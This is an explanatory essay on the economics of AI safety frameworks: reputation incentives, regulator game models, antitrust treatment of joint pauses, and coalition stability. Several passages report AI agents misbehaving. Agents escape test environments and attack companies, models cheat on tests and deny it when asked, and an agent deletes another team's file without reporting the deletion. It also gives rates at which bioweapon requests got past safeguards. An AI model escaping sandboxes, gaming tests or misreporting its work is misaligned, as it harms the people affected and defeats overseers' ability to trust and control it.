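Spending that a firm cannot recover if its customers leave, such as advertising, also serves as collateral for its promises. Data centres, one of an AI company's largest investments, are probably weaker collateral, because a company that lost its customers could rent the computers to a rival.

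### Where the incentive runs out

Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may not detect even after using a product. A customer who uses an AI system for accounting has no reason to notice that it would also help someone build a weapon. A fault that appears once in many millions of uses may stay hidden for years, and by then the developer may have replaced the system several times. Even when buyers do learn how safe a system is, they learn it late, and *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

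Reputation also restrains a developer less if it expects to win outright. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no premium is large enough to keep it honest, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in a repeated game with a known last round. An uncertain end weakens the incentive less, but can still lead a firm to cheat. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that it will win the race, and no longer need its customers' trust, at *h*. The future premium is then worth *m*(1 − *h*)/(0.1 + *h*). With a premium of 10 and *h* at 30%, that comes to 17.5, less than the 20 it saves by skipping the safety work, so it would cheat even if buyers were certain to find out. This happens once *h* exceeds about 27%. Reputation may therefore least restrain a developer that thinks it is close to the first-mover prize, and that developer has even less reason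 for care if skipping safety work also makes it faster.

A catastrophe that ended the market would leave no customers to punish anyone, and it would destroy the premium that a careful developer earns. If rivals' carelessness creates a 10% chance of such a catastrophe each year, a premium of 10 a year is worth 45 to the careful developer instead of 100. The chance that its own carelessness would be discovered must then rise from 20% to 44% to keep it careful. Carelessness by some developers weakens the market incentive for the others to be careful. A common rule that reduced the shared hazard would strengthen that incentive.

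A minimum standard can also help by reducing what a developer saves by cheating. If the law required enough safety work that the cheapest legal licence cost 50 to provide, a developer could save only 10 by cheating, and every premium in the table would halve. Shapiro finds that such a standard benefits buyers who want high quality but removes the cheapest option for those who would have chosen it. It also lowers the value of the good name that some firms have already built. If cheating is certain to be discovered, Shapiro's formula puts the value of a reputation for care at 22 for each licence sold per year before the standard and 11 after it. A careful developer may therefore oppose a standard it could easily meet, unless it values the reduction in shared danger more than the advantage it gives up.

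### One firm's accident, every firm's loss

Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell firms apart, poor quality at one firm reduces future sales for the whole industry. A careless firm then bears only part of the loss it causes, so it has less reason to be careful. The other firms bear the rest, which gives them a reason to make it take more care.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, US nuclear operators came to see themselves as dependent on one another. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", said the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes the remark from a 1994 study by Joseph Rees.

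Rees judged INPO highly successful. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it had several advantages: the industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish offenders. INPO twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, and the US testing centre could not block a release under the testing framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined.

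Barnett and King measured how far one firm's accident hurts others in the US chemical industry. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and compared the share prices of 735 firms over the following five days with the prices they would otherwise have expected. An accident of average severity cost the firm responsible about 1.4% of its market value. The effect on other firms in the same line of business changed over time:

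| Period | Average loss to other firms |
|---|---|
| Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984 | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the industry's safety programme | About 1.1% |
| After the programme began in late 1989 | Negligible |

A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Investors apparently came to treat each later accident as evidence about chemical companies in general. The Responsible Care programme that followed seems to have stopped them from doing so.

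### A shared label without penalties

Investors' reactions do not show that the industry had become cleaner. Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. Companies assessed their own progress. A member of the trade association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

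King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what would be expected for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

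That gap is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that membership did harm is therefore weak, but they found no sign that it helped. Industry emissions fell by nearly half during the period, and improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that a common label can hide the differences that outsiders could use to single out poor performers.

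*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, corrected for the possibility that firms with worse problems choose to join. It compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants and also found no reduction in pollution for a given plant size. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%.

The results for accidents are better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. One plausible reason that accidents fell more than pollution is that a company pays for much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, and everyone can see it. Emissions mostly harm other people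 and are easier to overlook.

The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on members' accidents. An audit can reveal that a company has broken the rules, but someone still has to act on the finding.

The programme thus protected the industry's reputation but did little to reduce its pollution. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association can defend a shared reputation by changing public opinion without changing how its members behave. An AI framework that gave every signatory the same badge would carry this risk. Publishing each developer's results separately would reduce it.

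AI companies may already share a reputation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to prevent similar incidents. Any new law would probably also bind developers that had no such incident.

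### What AI customers can find out

Most public data on AI model safety come from the developers themselves, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Independent tests can make safety problems more likely to be discovered, and several now exist. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. A customer therefore cannot learn much by questioning the model.

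Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, compares models by name. It covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The results include:

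| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But the cheating rates of Google DeepMind's models range from 8% to 63%, so a developer's name can be a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats. The reputation argument depends on buyers being able to learn something about a developer's next product from its past ones. When they can't, they need a test of each release.

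The ranking does not show whether customers pay more for honesty. Businesses want an agent that does the work instead of faking it, and Gray Swan's results could help them choose one. But the companies at the top also sell some of the most capable models, so their sales might reflect ability alone. Measuring a premium for safety would require comparing what customers pay for equally capable models that differ in safety, or checking whether a developer loses business after a bad result. The tracker is too new for the second test.

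A public ranking covers only the hazards it tests for, and only in the models that developers release. It would not have warned customers about the agents that attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI.

### Reviewers and staff

Outside reviewers with access to a company can discover more than its customers can, but a company that lets them in risks public criticism. METR, for example, criticized Anthropic's report on automated research. A developer that refused such a review would have avoided the criticism, and an inexperienced buyer might take the lack of criticism as a sign that the developer had no problems. If every developer had to accept the same reviews, accepting them would no longer put a developer at a disadvantage.

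Employees see still more, and a company that depends on scarce researchers has reason to care what they think. If responsible practices attract recruits, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" assumes, resignations are the penalty for irresponsible ones. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit his job there. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

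These departures show that some employees are willing to give up a job over safety, but not how much the departures harmed the companies or whether they led either one to change course. Coxon's warning covered both employers, so it gave neither much of an advantage over the other. When the most worried employees leave, a company loses the people most likely to notice and report the next problem.

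### A customer that penalised restraint

The reputation argument depends on customers wanting safety, but the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic had asked for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

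A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

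This customer penalized restraint, unsurprisingly, since the restrictions would have protected other people by limiting what the buyer could do with the product. The case concerns one unusually powerful customer, and other buyers may think better of a company that refuses such work. But it shows what can happen to a developer that sets a limit alone. If every capable supplier had imposed the same two restrictions, the Pentagon could not have obtained an unrestricted model from a competitor, and singling out one company would have achieved less. A rule requiring all suppliers to impose those restrictions would need the support of the government, which in this case was the customer objecting to them.

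### When safety pays for itself

The market rewards some safety work even without reputation, because customers notice at once when it is missing. Suppose that skipping the 20 units of safety work in the earlier example made the product so unreliable that buyers immediately paid 25 less. The developer would lose 5 by skipping it. If buyers immediately paid only 8 less, the developer would gain 12, and every premium in the first table would fall by 40%. If buyers noticed nothing, the developer would gain the full 20.

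Work that stops agents from cheating belongs largely in the first group. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A customer who lost such a file would have good reason to change supplier. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A developer that fixes the cheating to please its customers may therefore also reduce some larger dangers.

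Safeguards against misuse are harder to sell. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 6.2% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% of the time. The difference could matter a great deal to the victims of an attack, but a company buying a coding assistant gains almost nothing from stronger safeguards unless it fears scandal or legal liability. Askell and colleagues describe a similar problem with facial recognition, where the people at risk from abuse often aren't the buyers. Microsoft responded by calling for regulation to require all companies to invest in safeguards.

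When only one developer delays a release for safety, it usually loses business and gains nothing in return. Its customers have to use an older system for longer, and some will move to a rival. Customers may reward the delay if the earlier version would have failed in ways they could see, as a buyer of accounting software might prefer a late release to a faulty one. But if the developer spends the extra months studying a rare and catastrophic failure, customers can seldom tell that it did the work, and most of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product.

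Market pressure may draw safety work away from dangers that no public ranking measures. A developer with a fixed safety budget gains more from improving its place in a public ranking of how often models cheat than from investigating an unranked danger. A shared framework that required only what customers already check would be easy for developers to meet, but it would change little. A framework can add the most where buyers cannot see the danger or are not the ones harmed by it, though developers also have the strongest reason to break the rules in those cases.

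## What users and regulators gain or lose

Customers often can't tell whether a developer has done its safety work, so many frameworks rely on a regulator to check. But regulators have costs and interests of their own, and may not enforce the rules. Users may also lose more from a framework than they gain, even if it suits developers and regulators.

### A game with three players

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators together. Each user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, each developer whether to comply with safety rules, and each regulator whether to enforce them. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of working out the best choice.

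One set of values from the paper gives these payoffs when a user adopts the system:

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Defects | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Defects | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

ε is the benefit a user gets from an unsafe system, as a fraction of the normal benefit. It is negative if the system does the user more harm than good. A user who doesn't adopt the system gets 0. A developer that complies then loses the 0.5 it spent on safety, and a regulator that enforces loses the 0.5 it spent on monitoring.

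Each group's best choice depends on the others:

- Users do better by adopting if *y* + ε(1 − *y*) is above 0, where *y* is the share of developers that comply. If ε is −0.1, one compliant developer in 11 is enough to reach that point. If ε is −1, half must comply.
- Developers do better by complying if the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators that enforce, is above one third.
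- Regulators never do better by enforcing. With users adopting, it costs them 0.5 if the developer complies and 1 if it defects.

Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers defect. A larger fine makes no difference because nobody imposes it. If ε is negative, users stay away and everyone gets 0. Safe adoption with enforcement would have given the three groups 4, 3.5 and 3.5, so all of them meet the participation condition, but regulators fail the compliance condition.

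If ε is 0.2, users adopt the unsafe system anyway and get 0.8. Enforced rules would raise users' payoff to 4 but lower the developer's and the regulator's from 4 to 3.5 each, so neither would want the framework. Users would gain 3.2, which is more than enough to cover their total loss of 1, perhaps through higher prices and taxes.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewards a regulator for catching a developer that defects. With a reward of 2 and every user adopting, enforcement benefits regulators only while more than a third of developers are defecting. Once fewer defect, regulators enforce less and developers start defecting again, which can produce an endless cycle. A reward of 10.5 would lower that threshold to 5%, but no reward lowers it to zero.

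The second remedy is to let users see which regulators do their job, so that they adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses the payoff of 4 it gets from adoption. Even when all developers comply and there are no violations to catch, regulators still do better by enforcing the rules, as long as more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt on these terms.

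Conditional trust, where users adopt a system only if regulators enforce the rules, can make users worse off when enforcement costs more than adoption brings in. At a cost of 5, regulators don't enforce when developers comply, so these users get nothing, even where an unsafe system would have given them a payoff of 0.8.

The model also assumes that an unsafe system harms only the people who adopt it. Discerning users are a much weaker safeguard against dangers that fall mostly on others, such as someone using a system to start a pandemic.

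### Users who stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song et al., 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. Suppose a developer earns 4 each time a user adopts its system, safety costs it 0.5 each time, and they interact for ten rounds. A user who always checks will drop an unsafe system after the first round, so the developer would average 0.4 per round instead of the 3.5 it would earn by complying. The user's checking therefore gives the developer a financial reason to comply even without a fine.

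Checking whether a system is safe takes time and money, so when every system is safe, users who don't check do better than those who do, and others copy them. A developer whose users never check earns 4 by defecting and 3.5 by complying, so it will comply only if the penalty for defecting is above 0.5.

Bashir and colleagues find three lasting outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that are popular, and safe systems that are popular. The third outcome occurs when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and occasional checks remain practical for users. Publishing audit results in a form that users can understand would make those checks easier.

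In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the users, developers and regulators in Alalawi's game. In single-round games, conditional trust made agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more willing to adopt, comply and enforce. It made agents based on Mistral Large less willing, and they mostly refused to adopt or cooperate. Over ten rounds without conditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's became less cooperative early on and then recovered. The results are weak evidence of how real users and regulators would behave, because both models are now old and they responded so differently to the same payoffs.

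### What regulators need and want

Enforcement is likely to be expensive for advanced AI. Alalawi and colleagues note that testing the most capable systems takes costly hardware and scarce experts, and that public institutions compete with developers for both. They suggest that governments build their own testing capacity and subsidise organisations that test systems well.

Regulators also depend on developers for information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In Alalawi's game, a regulator that enforces the rules always catches a developer that defects. If a developer could use its control of the evidence to cut the chance of being caught to 20%, the fine needed to deter it would rise from just over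 0.5 to just over 2.5, even if every user adopted and every regulator enforced the rules.

Governments also compete for AI companies. Alalawi and colleagues leave this out of their model but note that developers may move to places with lighter rules. Suppose two governments each receive 4 from a local developer, spend 0.5 if they enforce strict rules, and gain 2 in safety if both are strict. Each gets 5.5 if both are strict and 4 if both are lax. If only one is strict and its developer moves, the strict government gets −0.5 and the lax one gets 8. The governments then face their own prisoner's dilemma. Applying the rules to every system sold in a country, wherever its developer is based, would reduce the benefit of moving.

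### Paying regulators to be vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how governments should pay private regulators. In a "regulatory market", the government licenses these regulators and requires AI companies to hire one. Amodei suggests such a market as one way to organise frontier model testing.

In the model, a careful regulator spends 1 more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless regulator catches none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be.

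Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Companies behave safely under a careful regulator, so that regulator never collects a bounty and ends up with a payoff of −1, while a careless regulator gets 0. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies learn that they can be unsafe. Bova and colleagues compare the resulting false sense of safety to the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

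One recommendation is to pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. If the payment is 1.2 and being careful costs an extra 1, a careful regulator whose companies are safe ends up with 0.2, while a careless one whose companies are unsafe loses the payment and ends up with 0. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

This works less well if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. A careful regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both competing companies, which happens 36% of the time, and it loses about 0.57 on average. A payment above about 2.8 would still make care worthwhile, but Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments also encourage regulators to slow companies down when the risks are low. They judge this mainly by the companies' own payoffs, and accept that larger payments may be justified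 if unsafe AI seriously harms others.

The government also has to find out what its regulators missed. It can do this when a fault soon causes visible damage, but a rare and catastrophic fault might stay hidden until it is too late to take back anyone's payment.

### The cartel objection

Developers could benefit from a slowdown even if it did nothing for safety. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers spend heavily on new models partly because their rivals do, so they can all save money by slowing down together.
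2. Users bear the cost, because they get better products later than competition would have delivered them.
3. Safety rules keep out newcomers that might otherwise offer users something better.
4. Developers hold most of the evidence about the danger, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are exaggerating it.

If all four are true, developers' support for a framework is no evidence that the public gains from it.

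The first premise depends on whether racing is profitable in the short run, which RAND's repeated game left open. If developers earn less while racing, they would profit from a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. If they earn more, a slowdown would cost them money, and only AI's dangers could justify it. Outsiders would need to see the companies' accounts to tell which is true.

The second premise is true of almost any limit on speed, but users may still gain more in safety than they lose in waiting. Whether the third is true depends on how the rules treat small companies. Audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Amodei proposes mandatory tests only for models above a computing-power threshold. That would spare most newcomers, though not one that had grown large enough to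 challenge the leaders. The fourth premise is weaker when independent evaluators test the models and publish what they find.

Several critics have questioned the AI companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

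The investor David Sacks raised a different objection, which applies even if the companies are sincere. He called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), referring to the US offices that issue driving licences. He thought it would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China.

In the post that set off this exchange, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". That concedes a point about benefits but does not answer the charge of excluding competitors. He answers that charge better in his policy essay, where he would let the government block a model only if it posed one of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also calls for protection against political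 favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He compares the regulator he has in mind to the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft but has not ended competition between their makers. These limits would make it harder to use the rules against newcomers, but they would not stop the leading developers from agreeing privately to hold back.

### How US antitrust law treats a joint pause

US law already guards against private agreements of this kind, and may also prevent useful ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds of agreement *per se*, meaning without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree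 to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement.

The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. His analysis covers several versions, along with a pause required by law:

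| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still restricts the others |
| Developers formally agree to pause | High, because a court may find the agreement illegal *per se* |
| A statute requires developers to stop at certain capabilities | Mostly absent, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

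A pause that each developer chooses alone is the safest legally but would achieve little. Commitments, notification, inspections and penalties would make a joint pause more effective and help developers meet the compliance condition, but they would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Arguing that the pause protects the public may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell mainly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and treble damages, or three times the proven harm.

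In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The alleged agreement began with Amodei's essay on pacing, which the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

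Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint uses both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a series of public statements amounted to an agreement. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

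By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such a law could resemble the existing exemption for cybersecurity information, which Lawfare has suggested as a model, but it would not permit an agreement on speed.

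New guidance may be more likely. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, including letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One expert said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes already leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

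Guidance would probably help joint testing and information sharing most, which restrict output least. It would offer less protection to a private agreement on speed, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

### What users lose by waiting

How much users lose from a delay depends on how long they would otherwise enjoy the benefits and how much danger the delay removes. Gan's figures for three racing labs allow a rough calculation. Suppose the AI at the end of the takeoff period is worth one unit a month to a user, and a catastrophe would destroy that benefit. If the labs raced, one user would have 40 years left to enjoy it, and another, who is old or ill, would have five.

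| Arrangement | Extra wait | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Expected months of benefit, 40-year user | Expected months of benefit, 5-year user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 25% | 120 | 15 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 12 months | 53% | 248 | 25 |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 51 months | 94% | 403 | 8 |

Both users prefer the 12-month delay to the race. With the longer delay, the second user would have only nine months left to benefit and would rather risk a race. The same rule can therefore meet the participation condition for most users but not for some.

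These figures come from a very dangerous scenario. If a year's delay lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 2% to 1%, both users would lose, with the first's expected benefit falling from 470 months to 463 and the second's from 59 to 48. The calculation also omits the chance that a catastrophe would kill the users, which favours delay, and the chance that earlier AI would save their lives, which favours speed. A patient could die because a treatment that would have cured them arrived a few months late.

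For medicines, however, patients may be waiting on regulatory approval rather than AI progress. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He argues that regulators should prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments once the simulations prove reliable. If that cut six months from approval, it would offset a six-month delay in the AI that discovered the drug. Governments could thus limit the speed of AI development while helping patients receive its benefits sooner.

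Delay also affects people in ways unrelated to their use of AI products. Amodei thinks policy can help by slowing job losses and giving society time to adapt. A worker whose job is at risk might welcome a slowdown, even if a subscriber would resent it.

### Telling a safety rule from a cartel

A cartel and a safety agreement can both slow development, so regulators have to tell them apart by their terms. One useful test is whether the developers would still want the agreement if there were no danger. They would if it saved them more in research spending than it cost them in sales, and in that case regulators should be suspicious.

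The conditions for starting and ending the restriction also matter. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers pause when a model fails a test and resume once it meets a defined safety threshold. A cartel would have no reason to resume competition when a particular danger passed. The restriction should also cover only what creates the danger. Limits on training a hazardous model may protect the public, but an agreement on subscription prices would not. The engineers' ban on competitive bidding did not meet this standard, because it removed price competition without requiring any engineer to work more safely.

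Newcomers need a way to qualify by showing that their systems are safe, without permission from the companies they hope to displace. Someone other than the developers also has to make the decisions. OpenAI itself argued in June 2026 that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But companies can lobby a government agency and politicians can use it against companies they dislike, so government control is not a complete answer. Independent tests, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would make both kinds of abuse easier to detect and correct.

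### Sharing the proceeds

Some users would lose even under a well-designed rule, but developers could compensate them out of their own gains. One way to do this would be the Windfall Clause, a profit-sharing promise that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 and that Bova and colleagues mention as a possible voluntary agreement.

Such a promise could also make the race less intense. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, the winner gets 100 and the runner-up 20, so each competitor expects 60 if both hold back and 50 if both race. If the competitors were two companies and the winner had to give 15 to the public, each would expect 52.5 from mutual restraint, which is still more than the 50 from racing with no framework. The reward for speed would also fall from 16 to 13, so a penalty that was certain to be imposed would have to exceed only 3, instead of 6, to deter a company from accelerating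 while its rival held back.

However, if the winner had to give away more than 20, both companies would prefer the original race and would agree to the framework only if a government compelled them. Users might need more than 20 to make up for a long delay, though they would also benefit from the reduced danger.

The winner may be powerful enough to refuse to make a windfall payment by the time it is due, like a leader that has promised to keep paying a rival. A tax is harder to avoid. Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. But a national tax would mostly benefit people in the country that collected it, while a slowdown would delay AI for users everywhere. Neither a tax nor a windfall payment could compensate people who died before a treatment arrived.

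## Rivals outside the framework and the terms of joining

A framework binds only the developers that join it. A developer that stays out still benefits when its rivals make their systems safer, but it neither pays for the safety work nor slows down, and it may overtake them while they do that work. A framework can therefore lose members one by one, even if all of them are better off with it than they would be with no framework.

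### How many members remain

Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. Barrett (1994) modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett explained that an agreement is self-enforcing if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, call the term a bit misleading, since economists use it to predict how many parties sign, not whether the signatories then keep the rules.

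*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives an example with five identical parties, which could be AI developers. Each developer that does the safety work gives up 4 units and provides a benefit of 3 units to every developer, including itself. A developer that did the work alone would lose 1 unit overall, so without an agreement nobody does it.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
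|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

When all five developers are members, one that leaves raises its payoff from 11 to 12, because the other four continue. The second to leave goes from 8 to 9, and the third from 5 to 6. The departures stop at two members. If one of those two left, the other would lose 1 by continuing, so it would stop too, and both would fall from 2 to 0. In general, the number of members that remain is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which is 4/3 here.

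All five developers are better off than they would be with no framework, so all five meet the participation condition. The three outsiders gain the most. Whether to join is a separate decision, in which a developer compares being inside the framework with being outside it while the others continue with it.

With 150 parties and the same payoffs, only two would join, although full membership would give each party 446. If the cost were 149 and the benefit 1, all 150 would join, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that a large group can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. Members can punish a departure only by ceasing to cooperate themselves. When many members remain and the benefits are large, this would hurt them too much for the threat to be credible.

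Outsiders in this model do not harm the members, but an AI developer outside a framework could take members' customers and perhaps the lead. Suppose each outsider also takes 3 from each member while the members hold back. The agreement then settles at four members, who get 5 each, while the outsider gets 24. If each outsider takes 9 instead, four members would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would abandon the agreement. A developer would then get 11 by staying and 0 by leaving, so it would stay. Fierce rivalry can therefore hold an agreement together if every serious rival belongs to it and the members notice a departure quickly, but the agreement cannot survive if even one strong rival never joins.

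### Terms that make joining worthwhile

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have joined. If the clause requires all five developers, each chooses between 11 and 0. But in the original example, four developers could still get 8 each by dropping the clause and proceeding without the fifth. A developer that expects this has good reason to stay out. The clause is most credible when a smaller group would gain nothing by proceeding. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries coordinate. For AI, a threshold based on the members' share of advanced computing power would probably work better than a count of members, because one large outsider matters more than several small ones.

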